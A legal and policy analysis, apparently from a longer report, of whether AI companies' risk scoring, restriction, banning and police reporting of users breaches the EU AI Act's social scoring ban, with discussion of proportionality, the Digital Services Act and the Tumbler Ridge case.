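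The answer changes if she has told the assistant that she wants to kill herself and then asks about poisons. The earlier conversation affects what the question means, so the provider has good reason to use it. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant for situations like this. The connection would weaken if the provider restricted all her chemistry questions, or still restricted them a year later.

FPF considers the ban relevant to personalised AI more generally. An assistant that remembers a user's illness can give her better advice about sleep or exercise, but a risk score can use the same memory. In the SyRI case, the Hague court warned that people become less willing to share information when they don't trust that it will be protected. A user who hides her depression from an assistant so that she can keep getting its help with chemistry would get worse help with both her health and her studies.

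### When another organisation uses the score

A company can lawfully create a score that another organisation then uses unlawfully. Genicot gives the example of credit scores in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Credit agencies designed them for banks, but landlords, employers and car insurers began to use them too. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls this "off-label" use, borrowing the term for prescribing a medicine for something other than its approved purpose. Genicot argues that in the EU, such use could turn a credit score into a prohibited social score.

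Using data for a new purpose doesn't always break the ban. A landlord could argue that a record of repaying loans has an apparent connection to paying rent on time, but an employer hiring a gardener would find it much harder to argue that the same record is connected to the job.

The same distinction applies to the microbiologist's flag. A company that sells synthetic DNA has an obvious interest in whether a customer might be building a pathogen, but her bank does not when it considers her for a mortgage. Her university falls in between, since it trusts her with dangerous materials but would be relying on a flag that may well be wrong. The AI company could also share responsibility for what these organisations do, particularly if it sold them the flag knowing how they would use it.

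AI companies could also warn one another about users they have banned. Feldman and colleagues propose exclusion lists with standard categories, which would make the unrelated-context test easier to pass because the receiving company would know why someone is on the list. Sharing the suspicious requests themselves would give that company more information and let it reach its own conclusion, but would also expose more of the user's conversations.

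A list without such limits could easily grow. Companies might add people for spam, disputed payments or offensive jokes, and then consult the list before giving anyone access to anything. It would then resemble the Dutch fraud register and, even more closely, China's blacklists.

### Reports to the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company confirmed that its staff had considered telling the police at the time, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

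OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then examined it. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", which the company's rules required for a report to the police. Fortune (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI said it tried not to over-enforce its policies, partly because a police visit can be distressing.

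The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. OpenAI gave the police this account too. The provincial government said that OpenAI representatives met its officials the day after the attack but did not mention any concerns about her, and that they asked for a police contact the following day.

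OpenAI has since described looser criteria for reporting users. It now recognises that someone may pose an imminent risk without naming a target, method or time in the conversation, and mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account if it were discovered today. Her letter, dated 26 February, says work with the experts began several months earlier, so some of these changes were probably under way before the attack. After meeting Canadian ministers, the company also promised a direct contact for the country's police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

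In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "grossly insufficient". He had already asked for a national reporting threshold to replace the ones AI companies set for themselves.

The case shows that a high reporting threshold can leave a future attacker unreported, although nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. But very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so OpenAI will probably report more harmless users under its new, lower threshold. A mistaken report could bring police to their door, which is far worse than losing a chatbot account.

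The EU's ban didn't apply to these events in Canada, but it would apply if OpenAI used an AI-based score to report someone in the EU. The unrelated-context test would rarely prevent such a report, because a threat has an apparent connection to preventing violence whether the user makes it in a conversation about school, work or health. The Commission also accepts that police may score people using behaviour from several contexts, if the data are relevant to preventing or investigating crime and the treatment is proportionate.

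The test matters more when other authorities learn of the report. Under SyRI's rules, for example, police and prosecutors couldn't request a SyRI project themselves but could ask for the risk reports it produced. An AI company's report to the police might similarly reach an office that issues gun licences, which would have an obvious reason to consider a threat of violence. It would be harder to justify using the report years later to reject someone for an office job, especially if the company had deleted the conversation and only the suspicion remained.

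## When is a restriction disproportionate to what the user did?

An AI company can break the ban even if it uses only relevant data, because the disproportionality test covers worse treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to people's social behaviour or its gravity. If the company flagged the microbiologist only because of her questions about pathogens, her data probably come from a related context, but she can still argue that the company treated her too harshly.

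### Weighing the treatment against the behaviour

The European Commission compares how severely the treatment affects a person, including their fundamental rights, with how serious their behaviour was. It also considers the aim of the treatment and the principle of proportionality. Under that principle, EU courts ask whether a measure is suited to its aim, whether a milder one would work as well and, if it passes both tests, whether its burden is still excessive. The Commission also considers ethics, fairness and social justice, which makes the result harder to predict. Laws for a particular sector can help by setting criteria and procedures. Lenders have detailed rules of this kind, but AI companies that screen their users for misuse have much less guidance.

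Treatment that lacks a legitimate aim is unjustified, however mild it is. Preventing a biological attack is a legitimate aim, but a company that used its safety flags to give worse service to customers who criticised it would have none. A legitimate aim isn't always enough. In one of the Commission's examples, an authority looks for fraud in student housing grants by considering applicants' internet connections, family status and education, criteria the Commission finds neither relevant nor justified.

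The Commission illustrates disproportionate treatment with a municipality that uses AI to score how trustworthy its residents are. The municipality blacklists people with low scores, withdraws their public benefits and watches them more closely. The reasons for low scores include returning library books late, putting rubbish out on the wrong day, paying local taxes late and not volunteering enough. Hardly anyone would defend this system, so the example is of little help in harder cases.

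Another of the Commission's examples is closer to AI safety because the aim is to prevent serious harm. A public agency profiles families to find children at risk, using parents' mental health, unemployment and social behaviour. It inspects the families its system selects and takes some children away, even where the parents have only missed a few doctor's appointments or received traffic fines. The Commission considers this disproportionate. On its reading, the seriousness of the feared harm can't by itself justify severe treatment based on trivial behaviour. The example leaves open whether a milder response, such as sending a social worker to talk to the parents, would have been allowed.

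### A test written for misbehaviour

A social score can be based on behaviour or on personal characteristics, but the disproportionality test mentions only behaviour. Genicot explains that people can be held responsible for what they do, but not for their age or their IQ test result. The word "gravity" also suggests that the drafters were imagining a system that punishes bad conduct. His example is a scheme proposed in the Chinese city of Changsha, in which residents would gain points for giving blood and lose them for traffic violations or for not paying their employees.

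The closest Western equivalent he finds is the points-based driving licence, which drivers can eventually lose if they repeatedly break traffic rules. Judging whether this penalty is proportionate is fairly easy, because the law defines each offence and people broadly agree that drunk driving is worse than parking badly.

A risk score works differently, because its developers look for anything that predicts the outcome. Genicot mentions lenders that consider how long applicants spend reading the terms and conditions, or whose numbers they have in their phones. It makes little sense to ask how grave it is to read terms and conditions quickly. He expects a bank to reply that its model is statistically valid and that each variable is only one of many. An AI company could similarly say that it restricts the microbiologist only because questions like hers predict misuse, not to punish her for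 asking them. This defence would be weaker than the bank's, because the company has seen too few real attackers to check its predictions properly.

The proportionality test is hardest to apply to users who have done nothing wrong. A sensible reading is that a company may treat them worse for a good reason, but their innocence counts heavily against severe treatment. Forbidding any worse treatment because their behaviour has no gravity would be too strict. The Commission accepts credit scoring based on income, and having a low income isn't misbehaviour. If the test didn't apply to innocent users at all, they would have less protection than guilty ones, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

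The Commission's car insurance example shows how acting on a prediction can be proportionate. An insurer may raise the premium of a driver whose tracking device shows that he speeds, provided the increase is proportionate to his risky driving. The insurer is predicting accidents, but it relies on something the driver did and could stop doing. Speeding is also dangerous whoever does it, whereas the danger of asking how a virus infects cells depends on who is asking, and the microbiologist could make herself look safer only by giving up part of her work. A user who invents an employer to get past a refusal is more like the speeding driver, because he has done something wrong that also makes misuse more likely.

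### Does a catastrophic risk justify acting early?

A company could argue that the harm it fears is so large that even a small chance of it justifies a restriction. A biological attack could kill thousands of people, whereas a wrongly restricted user loses some help from a chatbot. The company also can't wait for clear misbehaviour if the first sign might be the attack itself. Societies accept similar precautions. Airports search every passenger, and health authorities quarantine people who may have caught a dangerous disease, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing.

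Suppose a company has flagged 10,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious, about the same proportion as in the earlier example of a very accurate detector. Each malicious user has a one in 1,000 chance of using the model's full help to kill 1,000 people, so if the company did nothing, the expected number of deaths would be 100. Suppose also that withholding advanced biology help from all 10,000 users would prevent 90 of these deaths. Most people would probably accept 9,900 harmless users losing help with one subject to prevent that many deaths.

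Now suppose that closing all 10,000 accounts would prevent two more deaths. The harmless users would lose far more for a much smaller additional benefit, though some people would still choose to save the two lives. But if human reviewers could identify most of the malicious users, the company could close only those accounts and save nearly as many people. This milder option counts against closing every account, even though the possible disaster is just as large.

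In practice nobody knows these numbers, and the company would choose them itself. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can also justify almost any restriction, including a ban on all biologists.

The opposing argument is that a company shouldn't penalise people for what they might do, especially when nearly everyone it flags is harmless. Recital 42 of the AI Act supports this principle. The European Commission summarises it as saying that people should be judged on their actual behaviour and not on what an AI system predicts solely from their profile or personality. The recital explains a separate ban on predicting crimes, so it doesn't decide how the social scoring ban applies to an AI company. But the social scoring ban also compares the treatment with what the person did rather than with a prediction.

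The wording of the law therefore favours the user, but the Commission's reference to the aim of the treatment lets the company still count the possible catastrophe when assessing whether the restriction is proportionate. No court has decided how much weight the wording and the Commission's reference each deserve.

The two arguments conflict less if we distinguish precautions from punishments. An airport search takes minutes and applies to everyone, and a quarantine ends when the danger of infection has passed. Risk alone can justify precautions like these, which are limited to the danger and end when it does. A permanent ban works as a punishment, whatever the company calls it, so it should require evidence that the user did something wrong.

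On this view, the company could probably justify withholding advanced help with pathogens from the microbiologist while it found out what she does for a living. It would struggle to justify its actual response to her lawful questions, which was to give her a weaker model for everything, including preparing her lectures, without telling her or setting an end date.

### Is withholding a better model a penalty?

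Companies might avoid the problem by presenting access to stronger models as a privilege, arguing that vetted access gives some people something extra without punishing anyone.

The European Commission doesn't accept this argument in general. It says that rewards such as employment support and priority for housing or resettlement can disadvantage others. These rewards are often scarce, so a family that moves up the housing list pushes another family down. Access to an AI model is rarely scarce in this way, so when a company approves a security tester for its less restricted model, other users don't normally lose anything they had.

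A better comparison is the Commission's example of an online shop that uses AI to score its customers. Those who buy a lot and return little get faster returns, or refunds without sending the goods back. The Commission considers this lawful because the advantages are a proportionate reward for good behaviour and everyone else can still use the standard returns process.

Vetted access resembles the shop's scheme as long as unapproved users keep a useful ordinary service, as people whom OpenAI rejects for Daybreak do. But the company decides what counts as ordinary, so it could remove a capability from everyone and then return it to approved users as a privilege. Anthropic's early block on biology questions in Fable 5 would hardly have affected a historian, but a biologist lost the better model for most of her work. The company would have to show that the danger justified limiting the ordinary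 service in this way, and not just that the limits applied to everyone.

Vetted access also differs from the shop's reward because it mostly depends on what applicants can prove, rather than on something they did. That puts independent researchers at a disadvantage, but the ban may not cover vetted access, since a single check of someone's employer isn't a score. A rejected applicant has a stronger argument that the company penalised her if it relied on a risk score built from her past conversations.

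One way to tell a withheld privilege from a penalty is to compare the user with someone who opened an account that morning. The company has only withheld a privilege if both get the ordinary service, but it has penalised the existing user for her record if the newcomer gets a better one. By this measure the microbiologist was penalised, because a stranger with a new account could use the stronger model and she couldn't. Withdrawing vetted access from an approved user falls in between. The user is no worse off than a newcomer, but she may have accepted work that depends on the access, so the company should have a better reason to withdraw it than it would need to refuse it in the first place.

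### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

Social media companies have long had to decide when a user's record justifies a suspension, and EU law gives them some rules. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, deals with people who repeatedly break the law on online platforms. In the text published by the Council of the EU, a platform must suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", but it must warn them first and may suspend them only for a reasonable period. It has to assess each case individually and consider at least these factors:

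- how many illegal items the user posted within a given time
- what share of all the user's posts they made up
- how grave the misuse was, including its consequences
- what the user intended, where the platform can identify this

Platforms must also explain their policy in their terms and conditions, with examples of what they consider and how they decide the length of a suspension. They have to report how many suspensions they impose.

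Most of these factors would suit an AI company too, but the share of illegal posts would count against specialists if the company counted every flagged question instead. If ten of someone's 10,000 posts are illegal, he may have been careless, whereas ten out of 12 suggest that he opened the account to break the law. But nearly all of the microbiologist's questions might concern pathogens because she uses the assistant only at work. Article 23 avoids this problem by counting only manifestly illegal content, and asking how a virus infects cells isn't illegal.

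Under Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, someone who repeatedly posts illegal material is entitled to a warning and a suspension of limited length, so an AI company should have a strong reason for treating a person who asked lawful questions more harshly. The company could reply that AI misuse might help someone kill thousands of people, which an illegal post rarely does. That risk may justify acting before a warning in an emergency, but it doesn't explain why a restriction should never end. Article 23 is only a benchmark for applying the social scoring ban, however. It requires suspensions in certain cases and doesn't set a limit for every other sanction, so platforms can also enforce their own rules against lawful content.

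### Which AI services does Article 23 cover?

Article 23 applies to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022). An ordinary conversation with a chatbot reaches only the person who started it, so the microbiologist probably couldn't rely on Article 23, even if her company had suspended her. The DSA also exempts AI companies that are micro or small enterprises from most of the duties of platforms, according to the unofficial index *All DSA Articles*.

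Some parts of AI services are more public. For example, ChatGPT users can build customised versions of the assistant, called GPTs, and publish them in a store. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that these GPTs give ChatGPT important features of a platform and that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a platform and a search engine.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, but not as a platform. Additional duties, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights and public security, will apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They don't include Article 23, because it binds only platforms. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Tobias Mast (2026) considered the classification defensible, but explained that its consequences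 will depend on how the Commission applies it to a service that works differently from a traditional search engine.

The designation also leaves much of ChatGPT's position unclear. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function are only part of its audience there, and considers it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. The chat function might still come under the new duties indirectly, because OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and the chat function could be one, according to the paper.

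*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives an example of the resulting gap. The DSA should now cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election, but it may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have created a different problem. Platforms are often not liable for what their users upload, so OpenAI might have claimed the same protection for text its own model wrote.

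The store for GPTs could still be a platform in its own right. The threshold of 45 million monthly users applies only to the extra duties of very large services, and Article 23 also covers smaller platforms that aren't exempt. So Article 23 may well apply when OpenAI suspends someone for publishing illegal GPTs, but probably not when it suspends someone over a private conversation.

### Warnings, strikes and expiry

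OpenAI uses some of the methods in Article 23. In a DSA report covering February to December 2024, it described an automated system that tracked each account's policy violations and warned users that they might lose their accounts. If users kept violating the policies, OpenAI could cut off one service or close the whole account. People usually reviewed the individual violations that could lead to closure, and they handled appeals.

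OpenAI chose its response according to the service, the rule, the severity of the violation and the user's record. Many responses affected only what the user had published. For example, the company could disable the link to a shared conversation, or let a user keep using their GPT while blocking everyone else from it. Such restrictions are easy to defend as proportionate because they stop the harm to others and leave the rest of the account alone. They don't help when the danger comes from what the model tells the user in private.

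In a strike system, each confirmed violation adds a strike, and the penalty grows with the number of strikes. Its fairness depends partly on whether old strikes expire. Suppose a company closes an account after three strikes, and its software wrongly gives a specialist one strike a year. Without expiry, she loses her account in the third year, however well she behaves. If strikes expire after 90 days, she never has more than one. A user who breaks the rules every week still reaches three within a month.

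OpenAI's report mentions no expiry date for violations. Anthropic partly provides one by removing its extra filtering after a period with few or no violations. A patient attacker could exploit an expiry rule by waiting for his strikes to disappear. A company could reduce this risk by letting minor violations expire quickly and keeping serious, confirmed ones for longer. Old, unconfirmed suspicions are the hardest to justify keeping.

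### From a refused request to a permanent ban

Neither the AI Act nor the Commission says how much evidence each restriction needs. A simple calculation helps to show why the requirement should rise steeply. Let *p* be the probability that a user is malicious. Let *B* be the harm that a restriction would prevent if she is, beyond what milder measures already prevent, and *C* the harm it would do to her if she isn't. The restriction does more good than harm when

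*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *B*

In the earlier illustration, withholding biology help from 100 malicious users prevented 90 expected deaths, or 0.9 per user. Closing their accounts prevented only another 0.02 per user, 45 times less. Suppose that losing the whole account hurts a harmless user 20 times as much as losing biology help. The odds that a user is malicious would then have to be 900 times as high (45 × 20) to justify closing the account as to justify withholding biology help. Harsher measures do more damage to innocent people, and they also tend to add less protection, because milder measures have already removed much of the danger.

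No company can measure these quantities precisely, and a court wouldn't decide a case with this formula. But the same reasoning, combined with the factors in Article 23, suggests the following scale.

| Response | What the user loses | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one request | One answer | The content of the request |
| Asking about her purpose, or having a person review the account | Some time and privacy | A pattern of flagged requests |
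| Limiting help with one dangerous subject | Part of the service, until she resolves the doubt | A pattern that still looks suspicious when compared with honest specialists |
| Suspending the account for a fixed period | The whole service for a time | Repeated violations that a person has confirmed, normally after a warning |
| Closing the account permanently | The service and possibly her stored work | Grave or persistent misuse, confirmed by a person, and good evidence of intent |
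| Banning her from all the company's services | Every product, including unrelated ones | Also a specific reason to expect misuse of the other products |

A prediction can justify the first three responses, but the last three should depend on something the user did. A company needn't go through them in order. OpenAI's 2024 report lists uploading child sexual abuse material as grounds for closing an account, and few people would insist on a warning first. If someone asks for help making a nerve agent and names the people he wants to kill, the company should cut him off at once. When the evidence is alarming but unclear, it can suspend the account for a few days while a person reads the conversations. The suspension is a precaution only if the review takes place and the company reopens the account when the reviewer finds nothing.

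A ban from all of a company's products needs an additional reason because it covers products that had nothing to do with the misuse. As with another provider's ban, the reason has to be relevant, and breaking the rules on sexual roleplay is weak evidence of how someone will use accounting software. The company may still need to block new accounts so that a banned user can't immediately return, but it can do that for the service he misused without excluding him from the others.

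The same sanction can also be much harsher for one person than another. A student who loses a chatbot can switch to a competitor within minutes. A developer who has built her business on one company's models may lose her income, and a disabled user may lose a tool he relies on to write. The Commission wants all relevant circumstances considered, so a company should look at what a user could lose before it closes an account, especially if other providers might refuse the user because of the ban.

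## Does a safety purpose take profiling outside the ban?

The microbiologist's company could try to avoid both tests by arguing that the ban doesn't cover safety measures at all. Its best support is the lawful-evaluation clause, the last sentence of the EU AI Act's *Recital 31*, under which the ban "should not affect lawful evaluation practices of natural persons" that organisations carry out for a specific purpose and in accordance with EU and national law. Preventing biological attacks is a specific purpose.

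But almost every organisation that scores people can name a specific purpose. The Dutch tax office, for example, wanted to find inaccurate claims for childcare benefits. The clause also protects only lawful evaluation, and an evaluation that breaches the ban is unlawful because the ban is part of EU law. Finally, the clause is in a recital, which explains why the legislators adopted a provision and helps courts interpret it, but is not itself a rule.

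Other parts of Article 5 contain safety exceptions. The article bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, for law enforcement in public places, except for purposes that include preventing a terrorist attack. The ban on social scoring has no such exception. A company that asked a court to read one into the lawful-evaluation clause would have to explain why the legislators left it out of the article.

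### Scoring that the Commission accepts

The European Commission explains the clause by listing kinds of scoring that are "not per se prohibited", including credit scoring, insurance underwriting, fraud detection, police work and the scoring of users' behaviour on online platforms. An organisation that scores people in one of these ways must still have a specific purpose and use the score in a context related to the one its data came from. Any worse treatment that results must be justified and proportionate. The last two conditions are the ban's own tests, and the Commission's examples of lawful scoring repeat them.

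| Practice | Data the organisation may use | Limit on worse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Income, expenses and other financial circumstances | Consumer law must ensure fair treatment |
| Fraud detection | Transactions, technical data from the service, past history and other objectively relevant sources | Justified and proportionate as a consequence of the fraud |
| Safety on online platforms | Data relevant to the context and purpose | Not disproportionate to the gravity of the user's misbehaviour |
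| Targeted advertising | Relevant data, such as users' preferences | Not disproportionate, as exploitative price differences would be |
| Decisions about refugees' resettlement or employment | Relevant data from refugee camps, such as whether someone followed the rules | Migration law must keep the treatment justified and proportionate |

FPF likewise reads the credit example as placing credit scoring outside the ban only if the lender avoids data from unrelated contexts and doesn't treat people disproportionately. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) also concludes that the ban may cover some kinds of AI profiling, although legitimate scoring remains lawful.

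A safety purpose therefore does not by itself exempt profiling from the ban, but it affects how the tests apply. It gives the company a legitimate aim, without which any worse treatment of users would be unjustified. It also helps determine which data are relevant, so a company should define its purpose narrowly. If it wants to stop people from getting help with dangerous pathogens, a user's questions about pathogens are relevant and her shopping habits are not. With a purpose as broad as "keeping the service safe", it could argue that almost any data are relevant, but a regulator would have good reason not to believe it.

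### How close are the platform and fraud examples?

Of the Commission's examples, safety on online platforms is the closest to an AI company's position. The examples are only illustrations, so the same reasoning could apply to an AI assistant even if it is not legally an online platform.

The Commission, however, refers to platforms that profile users for safety "on their services". A dating site that looks for scammers protects its own members, whereas an AI company that looks for users planning a biological attack would mostly protect people who have never used its assistant. The company could reply that the misuse happens on its service, even if the harm happens elsewhere. A court would probably accept this, since it would be odd to let companies profile users to prevent scams but not to prevent mass murder.

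The reference to misbehaviour is a bigger problem for the company. The Commission compares the treatment with the gravity of what the user did wrong. That comparison can justify treating someone worse if they have repeatedly asked for help making nerve agents, but the microbiologist has done nothing wrong. The example allows the company to profile her along with everyone else, but gives it little support for treating her worse as a result.

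The fraud example is more helpful to AI companies in one respect, because the Commission explicitly accepts the use of a customer's history. A company can cite this as support for looking beyond the latest request. But here too the Commission describes the worse treatment as a consequence of fraudulent behaviour, not of a prediction.

A bank often has to act before it knows whether a payment is fraudulent. It may hold the payment, ask the customer whether she made it, and release the money if she did. The hold is easy to justify because the customer can resolve the doubt in minutes. An AI company could similarly ask the microbiologist about her work before restricting her.

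Fraud detectors are also easier to check, because cardholders complain about payments they didn't make. An AI company rarely finds out what a flagged user meant to do. It would therefore find it harder to show that its data are "objectively relevant", as the Commission requires in the fraud example, unless the connection to misuse is obvious from the data themselves.

### Why banks stand on firmer ground

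Banks look for customers who may be laundering money, much as an AI company looks for dangerous users, but EU law requires the banks to do it. In the European Commission's example, a bank uses AI to screen and profile its customers as anti-money-laundering legislation requires. The bank should use only the data specified in that legislation. That data must be objective and verifiable, and people must check the system's predictions.

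This makes both of the ban's tests easier for a bank to pass, because legislators have already decided which data are relevant and what procedure the bank must follow. EU consumer credit law does much the same for lenders, who may consider a borrower's income, assets and debts, but not information from social networks or sensitive data, such as health data.

Even so, the Commission doesn't give banks a blanket exemption from the social scoring ban. It says that complying with anti-money-laundering law "will ensure" that their systems fall outside the AI Act's separate ban on predicting crimes, but only that complying with such laws "may" keep a practice outside the social scoring ban.

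Legal duties don't prevent bad profiling either. In July 2024, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the bank ING had discriminated against two customers by blocking and checking their payments because their names didn't sound Dutch. Amnesty International Nederland (2024) cites this finding in a memo to the Dutch data protection authority, written with the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and the NJCM, the lawyers' committee that brought the SyRI case. The three groups call discriminatory risk profiling a common problem in the private sector, although a finding about two customers can't show how common it is.

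A bank can also comply with its duties by dropping customers it finds difficult to assess. If regulators punish it for missing a criminal but not for turning away an honest customer, it may be cheaper to close the accounts of a whole group than to check each member, a practice called de-risking. An AI company would have a similar incentive if the law punished it for every act of misuse it failed to prevent. It could refuse to serve people who work with pathogens rather than pay to find out which of them were dangerous. Anthropic's early block on biology questions affected such people in a similar way, although it restricted a subject rather than closing accounts.

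A duty like the banks' would also make the ban on predicting crimes more likely to apply to AI companies. That ban covers predictions based solely on profiling someone or assessing their personality. According to the Commission, it doesn't apply to a private company that profiles customers for its regular business and safety without trying to predict a specific crime. It may apply once the law requires the company to make such predictions. A law that ordered AI companies to identify likely bioterrorists would help them under the social scoring ban, but they would probably also need objective evidence and human review, as banks do.

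Even without such a law, an AI company can't be completely sure that it is outside the ban on predicting crimes. The companies the Commission has in mind as outside the ban are those that protect their own private interests and for which any link to crime is "purely accidental and secondary". A general score for breaking the terms of service fits this description fairly well, but a score for how likely someone is to build a biological weapon does not.

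### What Article 55 requires of AI companies

The largest AI developers have a legal duty to deal with misuse. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate the risks that may come from developing, releasing or using them. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, including threats to public health and security. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

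The duty covers the use of a model, so it presumably includes misuse by customers. It also continues after release, since under the EU AI Act's *Recital 114* providers should assess and mitigate the risks continuously. The duty has applied since August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce it from August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

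Like a bank, an AI company can therefore point to a legal duty, and not just its own policy, when it explains why it looks for misuse. But Article 55 sets a goal and lets the company decide how to reach it. It doesn't mention identity checks or the monitoring of individual users, and it doesn't specify which data a company should use.

The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, gives more detail. Its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about five to 15 such companies.

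The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives official support to some safety measures that AI companies already use. Companies that sign it promise to adopt appropriate safety measures. Its examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and "limiting API access to vetted users", a limit the company can relax as it learns how people use the model. We can't infer much about risk scores from this, though, because a company can vet users without scoring them.

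The chapter also suggests monitoring after a model's release by collecting information about people who break the rules for using it and about any incidents that follow, and it mentions logging methods that preserve privacy. A company thus has a good reason to record that someone used its model to write malware, but these examples don't require it to rate every other user by how likely they are to do the same.

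A company could follow the chapter and still break the ban. Under the chapter, safety measures should be proportionate to the risk from the model, but under the ban, worse treatment must be proportionate to the user's behaviour. Cutting off 10,000 biologists might be proportionate to the danger of a pandemic but disproportionate to what any of them had done. A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show compliance with Article 55 but not with Article 5. The signatories acknowledge that other EU laws continue to apply.

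The microbiologist could even cite the chapter against the company. Its signatories recognise the value of precise safety measures, and they give the example of reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A company that gave her a weaker model for everything, including her lecture notes, would find it hard to argue that its measure was precise.

The chapter contains one set of rules about particular people's data. Signatories must give some independent evaluators access to their models, including versions with few safeguards, so that the evaluators can look for dangerous capabilities. This work can look exactly like misuse, so signatories promise to use the test results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and not to train their models on the tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators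 who follow certain rules, such as not endangering public safety. Closing an evaluator's account because her tests triggered too many flags would probably break the promise not to retaliate.

These rules are the closest the chapter comes to the data rules for banks, but they protect only evaluators whom the company has accepted, so a security researcher who runs the same tests from an ordinary account can't rely on them. For ordinary users, neither Article 55 nor the chapter specifies which data a company must collect or may use in a risk score. The company has to decide which data is relevant and defend its choice under the ban.

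### How much suspicion is enough?

A company can make a good case that its safety profiling is plainly lawful. The Commission counts the scoring of platform users among legitimate practices and allows companies to use a customer's history to detect fraud. EU law also requires the largest developers to reduce the risk of misuse, so it would be strange for the EU to treat the obvious way of doing this as one of the worst uses of AI. The data also come from the company's own service and directly concern the danger. If the threat of enormous fines made the company stop profiling, it might block dangerous subjects for everyone, and the microbiologist would be worse off than if it had checked her.

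*Social Scoring Systems in the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* supports part of this case. It argues that the unrelated-context test doesn't prohibit scores based on data from the same context, and uses insurance as its example. But people can disagree about which data belong to a context. The paper treats credit history as related to insurance, while the Commission rejects using bank customers' spending data to price life insurance. Even if the data are related, the company still has to pass the disproportionality test.

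Amnesty International Nederland and its partners are much more suspicious of legitimate purposes, because they have seen what organisations do with them. One of their examples is DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, which pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. To catch students who claimed the grant while still living at home, DUO used an algorithm from 2012 to June 2023 to choose which students to visit. One criterion was how far a student lived from their parents.

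Amnesty found that DUO's method discriminated against students by race and by their social and economic situation, even though DUO had a specific and legitimate purpose and the distance to the parents' home was obviously connected to it. If the lawful-evaluation clause protected every organisation with a sensible purpose and plausible data, it might well have protected DUO.

Under the memo's proposals, an organisation would therefore have to meet a high bar before it could call its treatment of people proportionate, and would have to prove that its system is lawful. Amnesty and its partners would also count profiling people for money-laundering risk as social scoring. They think even a bank legally required to profile its customers should have to show that it does so fairly.

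The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) made similar demands in its response to the European AI Office's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024). It also worried that developers could escape the AI Act by converting a neural network, which learns from data, into a set of fixed rules. This is sometimes possible, and the rules would do the same job, but the Act might not cover them. ECNL wanted authorities to presume that the Act covers every predictive system unless its developer shows otherwise. The worry is realistic, since Amnesty and its partners were unsure whether the Act would cover DUO's algorithm, which also used fixed rules.

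Some of these groups' proposals go further than the Commission. Amnesty and its partners argue that data lose their connection with the original context once organisations share them in large partnerships. They are thinking mainly of Dutch public bodies that combine their records to look for fraud, sometimes with banks' help. The same principle would stop AI companies from sharing lists of banned users, even if each entry gave a clear and relevant reason. That seems too strict, because a company has good reason to want to know that another one caught a user seeking help with nerve agents. The Commission's test, whether the data have an apparent connection with the purpose, handles this case better.

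Genicot takes a position between the two sides. He sees the ban as a flexible tool against disproportionate scoring, and he thinks a score becomes illegal only through its use, so a good purpose can't establish in advance that it is legal. His reading fits the wording of the ban better than a general exemption for safety would. But it means a company may not know whether its system is lawful until a regulator or court has weighed the details.

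The two sides agree more than they seem to. Amnesty and its partners define risk profiling as something organisations do without a concrete sign that a particular person may break a rule. A user who asks how to make a nerve agent and names his intended victims has given such a sign, so the memo's objections to profiling wouldn't apply if a company cut off his access. Equally, no official example excuses disproportionate treatment by the company.

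The company and the civil-society groups disagree about people like the microbiologist, whose questions fit a suspicious pattern but show no wrongdoing. The company considers the pattern reason enough to restrict her until it knows more. Amnesty and its partners consider it a statistical suspicion that the company must justify to a high standard. The Commission expects companies to prove during inspections that their scoring is legitimate, as the civil-society groups wanted, but it didn't adopt the high threshold that ECNL proposed. It asks only for a case-by-case assessment of whether the treatment is proportionate.

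The disagreement matters less if the company asks the microbiologist about her work and lifts the restriction once she explains it. She would still lose some time because of a statistical pattern, but much less than if the company secretly and permanently gave her a weaker model.

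## Which other EU rules limit user profiling?

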